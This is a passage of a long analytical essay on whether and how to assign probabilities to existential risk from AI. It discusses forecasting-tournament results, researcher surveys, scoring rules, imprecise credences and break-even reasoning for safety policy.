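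Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, later complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions instead of focusing on the main points of disagreement. He also wrote that many of his colleagues saw recent AI progress as the kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

A survey after the tournament shows how much this mattered. Among the superforecasters who answered it, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225%. It rose to 1% when they had to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, and to 3% for extinction by 2200. For the experts, of whom fewer than 25 answered, the corresponding figures were 2%, 6% and 7%. The experts' median was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' at first, six times with AGI assumed, and little more than twice with another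 century added. (The last two questions asked about extinction from any cause, so the comparison is rough.)

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt in the spring of 2023 to find the roots of the disagreement. The Institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. After weeks of discussion, the concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Both groups expected that even the most useful evidence likely to arrive by 2030 would close only a small part of the gap.

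The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed much less about the next thousand years. For a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The sceptics saw a risk from AI but expected the world to change slowly, based more on their general picture of history than on anything specific to AI.

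### Checking the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probabilities each group had given to the AI developments that later occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
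| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Dividing the experts' probabilities for the four results by the superforecasters' gives likelihood ratios of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying these would give a combined ratio of about 65 if the results were independent, but the same improvement in language models underlies all four, so it is safer to use a ratio closer to that of a single result.

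Even if the superforecasters greatly corrected their view of AI progress, their estimates of extinction risk would stay well below the experts'. Their median was only 1% assuming AGI arrives by 2070, so a superforecaster with that estimate who became certain of AGI by then, and changed nothing else, would go no higher than 1%. The two groups' dates may no longer differ much. When the Institute questioned a newer panel in the spring of 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The panel used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

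The experts' better record on AI did not extend to other technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Perhaps experts tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and in AI this turned out to be right.

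Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

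The correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction, were all close to zero. This is only weak evidence that accuracy and worry are unrelated, because the groups differed so little in accuracy and many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

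### Seventy years of predictions

Three years is a short record, but people have been making predictions about AI since the 1950s. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 of when AI would match human abilities. Excluding predicted dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of writing, and those that had already proved wrong followed the same pattern.

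Psychologists who study expertise find that experts do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, which is why weather forecasters are good at their job. Someone who predicts when AI will arrive does so once or twice and may wait decades to learn whether they were right. Armstrong and colleagues recommend breaking such a problem into parts and using an explicit model where possible, much as Carlsmith later did with his six premises.

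Armstrong and colleagues also found that credentials could mislead. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend a summer at Dartmouth College working on machines that could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. They knew as much about computing as anyone and had divided the problem into sensible parts, but the work took many decades longer than they expected. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, predicted in a 1965 paper that early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties. Armstrong and colleagues call the paper astoundingly prescient.

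Dreyfus's critique looks a little less prescient now, because he also claimed that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language, which today's chatbots handle routinely. He was wrong about at least one limit of computers, as the Dartmouth group was wrong about timing. How accurate a record of predictions looks therefore depends on when someone checks it, and nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100.

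### Who answers, and what they are asked

Surveys of AI researchers might be a better guide to expert opinion than the tournament, which had few AI experts. In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15%. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts asked other respondents, chosen at random, how likely this outcome was to result from people being unable to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%.

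The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but estimates that double when the question becomes narrower are not very firm. Only 15% of the people contacted replied, so the rest could also change the result completely. The median for everyone contacted would be 1% if all the others had said 1%, and 20% if they had all said 20%.

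Members of the public are even more sensitive to wording. In a survey connected with the tournament, their median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events, it was one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. Experts presumably have firmer views, but the tournament's background material may have influenced them too. It listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5%.

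### How well scores detect exaggeration

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long and excellent record would not show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. Their argument depends on how forecasts are scored. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is never above zero, and higher scores are better.

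| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log, no event | Log, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 1 in a million | almost 0 | almost 1 | almost 0 | −13.8 |

Someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million loses almost no points each time the event fails to happen. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster, who knows the true probability of every event, and a cautious one, who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. In their example, the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. They find that each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the log score, or a trillion with the Brier score, before the perfect forecaster had a 95% chance of the better score.

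The numbers are so large because the cautious forecaster is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and never by more than one percentage point. Averaged over all events, this costs

0.01² / 4 = 0.000025 on the log score

0.01³ / 3 ≈ 0.00000033 on the Brier score

Luck affects scores far more. Depending on which events happen, a single log score typically varies by about 0.5 and a single Brier score by about 0.2. Averaging N forecasts divides this variation by √N, so reducing 0.5 to 0.000025, a factor of 20,000, requires 20,000², or 400 million, forecasts. For the Brier score, the factor is about 600,000, which requires 360 billion forecasts. Reaching 95% confidence requires several times more in each case.

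But the two forecasters in this example predict different events, so each has separate luck. If they answered the same questions, they would get identical scores on 99% of them, and most of the luck would cancel out. The number of forecasts needed would then fall to roughly 100,000 with either score. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a probability below 1%, so about 1,000 questions could be enough for a tournament that asked only about rare events.

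Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call systematic overestimation of such risks "simply empirically undetectable". Their older objection still applies, though. Even if a forecaster proved her skill on 300 rare accidents at ports and power stations, we would still have to decide whether that skill carries over to superintelligence.

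### Which way forecasters are likely to err

If scores can't correct an exaggeration about AI, it matters whether forecasters tend to exaggerate. Narayanan and Kapoor think they do. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and anyone with that belief can reasonably fear that the change will be for the worse. Among those who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. Forecasting also attracts many people from effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

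That difference could explain part of the gap between the two groups, but it doesn't show which group was right. Someone may go to such meetups because they already found the arguments convincing. The difference also makes the superforecasters' low estimates harder to attribute to the movement's influence.

Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons is that the log score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, from which they infer that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of her range. Her best report is the mean. If she thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, she should say 0.37%. They acknowledge this in a footnote but suggest that the median, here 0.1%, may be closer to what she believes. But the mean is the right figure for a bet, as with Bates's simulations, so reporting it isn't exaggeration.

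They mention that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the risk but leave these aside, because the high estimates are the ones people use to argue for restrictions. Several of these reasons seem at least as strong as the ones they give for overestimating it. AI researchers have invested their careers, and often a good deal of money, in the field. Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions about the next year or so, where expecting little change is usually right, and this habit would mislead them about a technology that changes quickly. Participants may also have been afraid of looking extreme. One who put the risk at 22% suspected that others had seen 10%, the highest estimate in the background material, as the doomsayers' position and had not wanted to exceed it. The forecasts also closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

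These effects are a reason to treat the tournament's two medians as the opinions of two particular groups in 2022 rather than as measurements with a known margin of error. Nobody knows how large any of the effects is, so they don't justify raising or lowering either median.

Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament and later for the forecasting website Metaculus, defends asking for such numbers anyway, because people understand words like "negligible" very differently and because forecasts that change over time can carry information that commentary lacks. In December 2021, when a magazine article predicted that Russia probably wouldn't invade Ukraine, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion at 34%. Two weeks before the invasion, they put it at 70%. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, but it applies less well to superintelligent AI, because the war forecasters kept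 getting news about troop movements and had their answer within months.

Hickman's better argument is that numbers let people compare how they would react to the same event. She imagines one person who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of the risk from AI to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

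The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, implies a total risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate. To be consistent, the person needed either an estimate of at most one in 10,000 after the attack or a higher original estimate. Nobody could have spotted the mistake if the person had called the risk "negligible" before the attack and "worrying" afterwards.

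## Whether to state one number, a range or none

Molly Hickman's example shows that stating numbers can expose an inconsistency that vague words would hide. But it doesn't follow that everyone should give a single number for the risk from superintelligence. People who dislike p(doom) object to different things. Some reject probabilities for any one-off event, even an election result. Others accept those probabilities but think that thin evidence supports only a range. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept precise probabilities for one-off events, but they object to the published numbers for AI because they think those numbers lack a sufficient basis.

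### Probabilities for events that happen once

Nobody can measure how often AI destroys humanity, because this century happens only once. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that probabilities for such events are still useful. He imagines a team of experts who conclude that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. Reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then is also very unlikely, but the three are not equally unlikely. "Unlikely" could mean a 5% chance or a 25% chance, and a space agency might plan differently for each.

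Critics say that giving a figure like 5% implies more precision than anyone has. Alexander cites forecasters' records in reply. Events that practised forecasters give a 20% chance tend to happen about 20% of the time, and superforecasters' estimates become less accurate when rounded, say from 23% to 20%. He imagines an oil trader who relies on figures from Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, such as a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. That trader will do better in the long run than one who always adds five percentage points. If someone insists that 17% isn't really a probability, Alexander is happy to call it something else and use it in the same way.

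This is a convincing reply to anyone who rejects all credences in unique events. Each election happens only once, but we can still check whether a forecaster's probabilities match how often the predicted results occur across many elections. The reply is weaker for superintelligence, as is Hickman's defence of war forecasts, because nobody can check the answer soon. Alexander concedes that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars or impeachment, but he thinks a number is still the clearest way to express a lightly held opinion.

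He also denies that a probability has to show how much the speaker knows. The right credence in heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin bent in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence the figure is based on can ask.

A forecaster who gives a single probability for an AI risk can also state how far particular news would move it. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and another has never been tossed. Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 50% for both. If each then lands heads once, the rule gives 52/103, or 50.5%, for the first coin and 2/3 for the second. The first estimate barely moves because it rests on 100 earlier tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls this stability "resiliency".

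### Uncertainty that nobody can measure

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can list what might happen but can't say how probable it is. In the same year John Maynard Keynes argued that judgement can't always put a number on an argument's probability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. Keynes later wrote that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" about matters such as the price of copper in twenty years or the obsolescence of a new invention.

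The analyst Daniel Ellsberg turned this idea into a test. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each of four bets pays $100 if it wins.

| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | $33.33 |
| II | black | $0 to $66.67 |
| III | red or yellow | $33.33 to $100 |
| IV | black or yellow | $66.67 |

Many people prefer I to II and also prefer IV to III, but no single credence b that the ball is black can justify both choices. Preferring I to II requires b to be below 1/3. Bet III loses only if the ball is black, so it wins with probability 1 − b. Bet IV wins with probability 2/3, so preferring it to III requires 1 − b to be below 2/3, which means b must be above 1/3.

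*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) argues that such choices are deliberate and orderly, although nobody can infer probabilities from them. They make sense for someone whose credence in black is a range from 0 to 2/3 and who picks the bet with the higher worst-case expected payoff. That person prefers bet I to bet II because its worst-case expected payoff is $33.33 rather than $0, and bet IV to bet III because it is $66.67 rather than $33.33.

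The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had a neat reply. Someone who is free to choose the colour can toss a coin, then bet on black if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. If the urn holds k black balls, the chance of winning is

½ × k/90 + ½ × (60 − k)/90 = 1/3

whatever k is. This bet is exactly as good as the one on red, so it seems silly to pay extra for red. People may also just suspect that whoever offers a bet on black has put few black balls in the urn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this explanation, as well as experiments in which Ellsberg's pattern was less common than most people assume.

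Raiffa's trick works because black and yellow are interchangeable. The ways a superintelligence might turn out have no comparable symmetry, so the case for stating a range is stronger for AI than for the urn.

### A committee of credences

Philosophers call a credence "imprecise" when a set or range of probabilities represents it instead of one number. One can picture the set as a committee in which each member holds one precise probability. Suppose the members' probabilities of failure range from 5% to 30%. When evidence arrives, each member updates by Bayes' rule. Evidence that is twice as likely if failure will occur as if it won't doubles each member's odds, so the lowest probability rises from 5% to about 9.5% and the highest from 30% to about 46%.

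The range is now wider, at 37 percentage points instead of 25, although the person has learned something. If all members agree on the likelihood ratio, the highest odds always remain the same multiple of the lowest, here about eight. The range shrinks only when evidence pushes the whole committee towards 0 or 1, which can take a great deal of evidence if the range starts out very wide:

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | A range that started at 0.1% to 99.9% |
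|---|---|
| 10 | 1% to 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 50% to 99.9999% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% to almost 100% |

A range of 0 to 100% never changes, because new evidence leaves probabilities of 0 and 100% where they are, and the probabilities between them still fill the range. Philosophers call this belief inertia. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aron Vallinder (*Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*) considers it quite a general problem for imprecise credences. Bradley (2022) replies in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that a large class of imprecise credences avoids it.

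The statistician Peter Walley offers one way to avoid it. He starts with every possible estimate of an event's frequency and gives each the weight of two imaginary trials. After n real trials without the event, the probability that it happens in the next one ranges from 0 to 2/(n + 2), with Laplace's answer of 1/(n + 2) in the middle. The range is 0 to 100% before any trials, 0 to 17% after ten, and 0 to 2% after a hundred.

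That is a sensible way to learn from a record, but superintelligence has no record, so there are no observations (n = 0). A useful range for AI has to start out narrower, and someone who couldn't justify a single number would then have to justify two, explaining, for example, why the range stops at 5% and not at 2%.

Some ranges have a clear justification. Suppose a person thinks there is a 70% chance that developers will release a dangerous system and a 60% chance that governments will react too slowly, but has no idea how the two events are related. The probability of both can't be above 60% or below 70% + 60% − 100% = 30%. The range of 30% to 60% reflects not knowing how the events are related, whereas multiplying the two numbers to get 42% would assume that they are independent. Bradley also offers imprecise credences as a solution to van Fraassen's cube factory. In a simple version,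 someone who sees no reason to prefer length, area or volume keeps all three answers and reports a range from 1/8 to 1/2.

Imprecise credences have another odd effect, which the philosopher Roger White illustrates with a coin. A friend knows whether some claim is true, but you have no idea, so your credence in it runs from 0 to 100%. The friend writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and hides which side is heads. Before the toss, your credence in heads is 50%. The coin then lands with the claim facing up. It has landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads now also runs from 0 to 100%. The same would have happened if the denial had faced up, so you knew before looking that you would lose your precise credence of 50%. This is strange, though it is easier to accept given that each member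 of the committee has updated correctly.

### When the members disagree about what to do

A range may not be enough to decide what to do. Suppose a shopkeeper puts the probability of a flood this year at 10% to 40%, and a flood would cost her $10,000. A $2,000 barrier would prevent all the damage. Sandbags for $700 would reduce the damage to $7,000.

| Credence in a flood | Expected cost of doing nothing | Of sandbags | Of the barrier |
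|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 | $1,400 | $2,000 |
| 20% | $2,000 | $2,100 | $2,000 |
| 40% | $4,000 | $3,500 | $2,000 |

The members below 20% would do nothing, and those above it would buy the barrier. The shopkeeper would stay undecided even if the barrier were $50 cheaper, like the leasing software that couldn't compare a van with a bike.

Theorists have proposed several rules for such cases:

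- Maximin expected utility picks the option whose worst expected result is best. The shopkeeper buys the barrier.
- Isaac Levi's rule, in its simplest form, allows any option that at least one member considers best. She may buy the barrier or do nothing, but sandbags are never best.
- Walley's rule, called maximality, excludes an option only if every member prefers the same alternative. Sandbags are now allowed too, because they beat the barrier at 10% and beat doing nothing at 40%.
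- Leonid Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst expected results. With equal weights she buys the barrier, but with 80% of the weight on the best result she does nothing.

So a person who refuses to choose a number may still have to choose a decision rule. Levi's and Walley's rules often leave the decision open. Maximin gives an answer, but that answer depends on the most pessimistic member of the committee, so the choice of members matters a great deal.

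### Two bets nobody should refuse

Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, thinks that no rule for making decisions with a range of probabilities works. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) begins with an example that makes ranges seem attractive. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems absurd, so perhaps an onlooker's credence should be a range such as 10% to 80%.

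Elga then offers two bets on some claim, one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. The person knows about both bets in advance, cares only about money and learns nothing in between. Accepting both guarantees a $5 profit, so nobody should refuse both. Someone with a single credence never refuses both, because A is worth taking at any credence below 60% and B at any credence above 40%. But if the person's credence is a range from 10% to 80%, each bet has a positive expected payoff at some probabilities in the range and a negative one at others. Under a permissive rule like Levi's, the person may then refuse A and later B.

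One solution is to bet as if the credence were the middle of the range, 45%. The person would then pay up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if the next object is toothpaste. Elga objects that this limit is just as precise as the credence that seemed absurd. A person could instead plan to accept B after refusing A. Elga answers that when B is offered, its payoffs and the person's beliefs are the same whether or not A was offered first, so it would be strange if being rational required different choices.

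Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jake Chandler, who wrote *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, and two other philosophers found a kind of rule that forbids refusing both bets. Elga acknowledged this in a correction. The rule has awkward results in other cases.

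Planning seems a better defence than Elga allows. The person knows about both bets in advance, so they can choose among four plans, and refusing both bets leaves them $5 worse off than accepting both, whatever happens. They can therefore rule out refusing both without assigning any probability to the claim. Elga's argument does show that people who use ranges can't safely treat each decision separately.

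Even if Elga is right, his conclusion would do little to settle arguments about AI. He says that the same evidence might permit several different precise credences. On his view, LeCun, Hinton and Yudkowsky should each have one number, but their numbers could differ.

Statisticians have a separate argument against precision. Suppose that two satellites will collide if they pass within 10 metres of each other, and tracking data point to a direct hit. If the tracking error has a standard deviation of σ metres in each of two directions, the usual calculation gives a collision probability of

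1 − e^(−10²/(2σ²))

The calculated probability of a collision is 86% with an error of 5 metres, but 0.005% with an error of 1,000 metres. Worse data make the satellites look safer, even when they are going to collide. *Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) reviews a theorem that generalises this. When nothing is known beforehand, any method that turns data into precise probabilities will often assign high confidence to certain false hypotheses.

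A defender of precise probabilities can answer that most satellites with such vague tracking data will miss each other. The theorem also assumes an agreed statistical model, which nobody has for superintelligence. Still, the satellite example is a reason to be wary of low estimates of AI risk, because a tiny probability can come from knowing very little.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper had a more radical reason for distrusting long-range forecasts. He argued in the 1950s that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically, because the growth of knowledge strongly affects it and nobody can predict scientifically what people will discover. Anyone who could, he reasoned, would already know it. The physicist David Deutsch developed the idea in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls attempts to foresee the effects of future knowledge "prophecy".

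Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the podcast *Increments*, use this argument against credences about the distant future. In *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, they respond to all five of Alexander's arguments and say they are not defending the view that probabilities are just frequencies. Applied to AI, the argument is that the outcome depends on what researchers will learn about controlling a superintelligence, which nobody can know today.

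Popper is right that we can't know the content of a discovery in advance, but a forecast may not need it. Nobody in 1975 could have described the chips of 2005, yet people who extended the trend in transistor numbers were roughly right about how many those chips would have. A mathematician who has no proof of a conjecture can also give even odds that someone will prove it by 2040. A follower of Popper could ask why the odds are even and not one in five. That is a good question about AI too, because we have no similar trend from which to estimate how soon people will learn to control a superintelligence. But it is just as good a question for someone who is confident that they will learn in time.

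Masrani also objects to comparing such credences with probabilities that come from data. In *The Precipice* (2020), for example, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in a million from asteroids and comets and about 1 in 10 from AI. The asteroid and comet figure depends largely on counts of asteroids, while the AI figure is a judgement. Dividing the AI figure by the other makes AI seem 100,000 times as dangerous, a far more precise comparison than Ord could justify.

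The figures for AI and asteroids can be compared even though their support is very different. Suppose the right credence for AI is a range from 0.1% to 50%. Even the bottom of that range is a thousand times Ord's figure for asteroids. Anyone who rejects the comparison has to argue that 0.1% is too high, which is a claim about the size of the risk.

Masrani prefers to choose actions without probabilities. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* he recommends proposing and criticising ideas until only one survives, then acting on it, with more rounds of criticism for more important decisions. This is a good way to improve a plan, but it may not leave a single survivor before a deadline. Two plans can also both survive because each fails only in a situation where the other works. The critics then have to judge which situation deserves more weight, which is very close to judging which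 is more likely.

A milder alternative is to describe the risk in words. The blog post *The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk* objects that a range of 10% to 50% rules out 9% and 51%, which nobody could have grounds to do. It suggests that an honest interval for an unprecedented long-term risk is probably about 1% to 99%, so "grave risk" may be as accurate as anyone can be. But even this interval is a numerical claim that two well-known people would dispute, since it excludes LeCun's 0.01% and Yudkowsky's 99.5%.

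### Radical uncertainty

Knight's uncertainty concerns events that people can list. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King use the term "radical uncertainty" for situations in which people can't imagine everything relevant that might happen. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), they advise decision-makers to ask "what is going on here?" and to look for plans that would work in many possible futures.

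Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, apply the idea to the most advanced AI systems. They think that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the outcomes. They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that the worst event so far is the worst that could happen. They still want numbers, though. They propose that an agency write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes and send them to insurance underwriters, who would estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. The agency would combine the estimates, publish them and write another story, so each round would add an event that nobody had imagined before.

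Their model is an American terrorism insurance programme that asked insurers to estimate the losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Insurers can do this well because they know what the buildings are worth and who works in them. However, the programme did not ask how likely such an attack was. An underwriter estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe would have to rely on judgement, like everyone else.

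The more detailed a story about a catastrophe is, the harder it is to use in estimating the total probability. A story that names a street corner will almost never come true exactly as written, so someone has to decide how many similar catastrophes it represents. The stories could still be very useful for finding dangers nobody has prepared for, even if the total probability remains a guess.

### What an action reveals

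A common reply to people who refuse to state a probability is that they still have to act, and their actions reveal one anyway. If the shopkeeper spends $2,000 to avoid a loss of $10,000, she is behaving as if a flood were at least 20% likely, whatever she says about uncertainty. Keynes partly conceded this. Right after saying that "we simply do not know", he added that the need to act makes people behave as if they had multiplied every advantage by its probability.

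But her purchase shows only that she thought the barrier was worth buying. She could have bought it with a credence of 20%, 35% or 90%, with a range and a maximin rule, or because she dislikes flood damage. To find an exact credence, an observer would have to see what she does at many prices, and she may have no settled answer at some of them. If someone forces her to choose at those prices, her choice may be arbitrary and so not reveal a credence.

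Kay and King describe how, in 2011, Barack Obama's advisers gave probabilities from about 40% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular house in Pakistan. Obama said it was basically fifty-fifty and later ordered the raid. If he thought a 40% chance was enough to justify the raid, he didn't need to narrow the range. If he thought the raid worthwhile only above 60%, he had to judge whether the probability was above 60%, but he still didn't need an exact figure. So acting commits people to some judgement about probability, but often only about whether it is above or below a threshold.

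### What a forecaster would have to report

Each view asks something different of a forecaster who has to write about the risk from superintelligence.

| View | What the forecaster should report |
|---|---|
| Every credence should be one number | The number, its deadline and conditions, and how far specified evidence would move it |
| The evidence supports only a range | Both ends, the reason for excluding values beyond them, and the decision rule behind any advice |
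| Unique events have no useful probability | The mechanism, the best criticisms of it, and measured rates only for things that repeat, such as how often an AI agent breaks rules in tests |
| Probabilities are fine, but these ones are unreliable | The model or past cases behind the number, or a plain statement that there are none |

The third view is the hardest to defend, because it would also require election forecasters with excellent records to stop giving numbers. A forecaster could satisfy the fourth and still give a number by saying "about 10%, based on my own judgement and no validated model". Narayanan and Kapoor could not call that dishonest, though they might still have other objections.

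Anyone who reports a range should explain what kind it is. Carlsmith's 1% to 10% was the range over which his single best guess moved with his mood. The tournament experts' 0.25% to 12% covered the middle half of the group's estimates, and most of the experts may have had quite definite opinions. An imprecise credence of 1% to 10% would mean that one person, after thinking it through, finds no reason to prefer any figure in that range over another. More reflection might steady Carlsmith's guess, but it would narrow an imprecise credence only if it turned up a new reason.

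## Deciding on the strength of the estimate

A government doesn't need to know the exact risk from superintelligence to decide whether a safety measure is worthwhile. It only needs to know whether the risk is above the level at which the measure breaks even. Let p be the probability of failure without the measure, r the share of that risk the measure removes, and c its cost as a share of everything at stake. The measure lowers the probability of failure by p × r, so it is worth its cost if

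p × r > c, or p > c / r

Suppose a measure costs 1% of what is at stake and halves the risk. It is worth taking if the risk is above 2% (0.01/0.5). A measure that costs 0.01% and removes a tenth of the risk is worth taking if the risk is above 0.1% (0.0001/0.1). In the 2022 forecasting tournament, estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about 0.4% (the median superforecaster) to 12% (the experts' upper quartile).

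| Risk without the measure | Expensive measure: benefit minus cost | Cheap measure: benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.2% − 1% = −0.8% | 0.04% − 0.01% = 0.03% |
| 3% | 1.5% − 1% = 0.5% | 0.3% − 0.01% = 0.29% |
| 12% | 6% − 1% = 5% | 1.2% − 0.01% = 1.19% |

The expensive measure is a bad idea at the low end of the range and a very good one at the high end, but the cheap measure is worth taking across the whole range. People whose estimates differ by a factor of thirty can therefore agree on the cheap measure.

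When two measures cost the same, the choice between them may not depend on the size of the risk, because the better one is whichever removes the larger share of it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) compares ways for an AI developer to pay for safety research, first with a 75% probability of catastrophe and then with 25%. The lower probability changed the levels of risk but not the ranking of the options. So people who accept the model's other assumptions can agree on a plan even if they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

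Nobody knows r any better than p. If the expensive measure might remove anything from 5% to 50% of the risk, its break-even point could be anywhere from 2% to 20%, and a measure that increases the risk has no break-even point. The formula also leaves out who pays and whether it would be better to wait and learn more first.

Moreover, p has to be the risk without the measure, which is not what forecasters usually estimate. A commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. A forecaster should put the chance of extinction near zero, but people still need to deflect the asteroid. Similarly, a forecaster who puts the risk from AI at 1.5% because she expects governments to adopt the expensive measure must think the risk would be 3% without it. Since 3% is above the 2% threshold, the measure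 is worth adopting, even though her forecast is below the threshold.

### What a state owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using the published estimates in this way at all. They argue that a state owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, unlike someone who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby, which other people can ignore. In a liberal democracy, that explanation shouldn't rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This matters most when a policy imposes large burdens that fall much more heavily on some people than on others. For example, a government that restricted the open release of AI models would have to persuade the people and companies who benefit from open models to make a sacrifice because of a speculative future risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think that no existing estimate can justify such a restriction.

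Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials interpret the estimates quantitatively. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if that person's estimate were about a thousand times lower.

They recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they consider them unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. They promise to defend this claim in a later essay.

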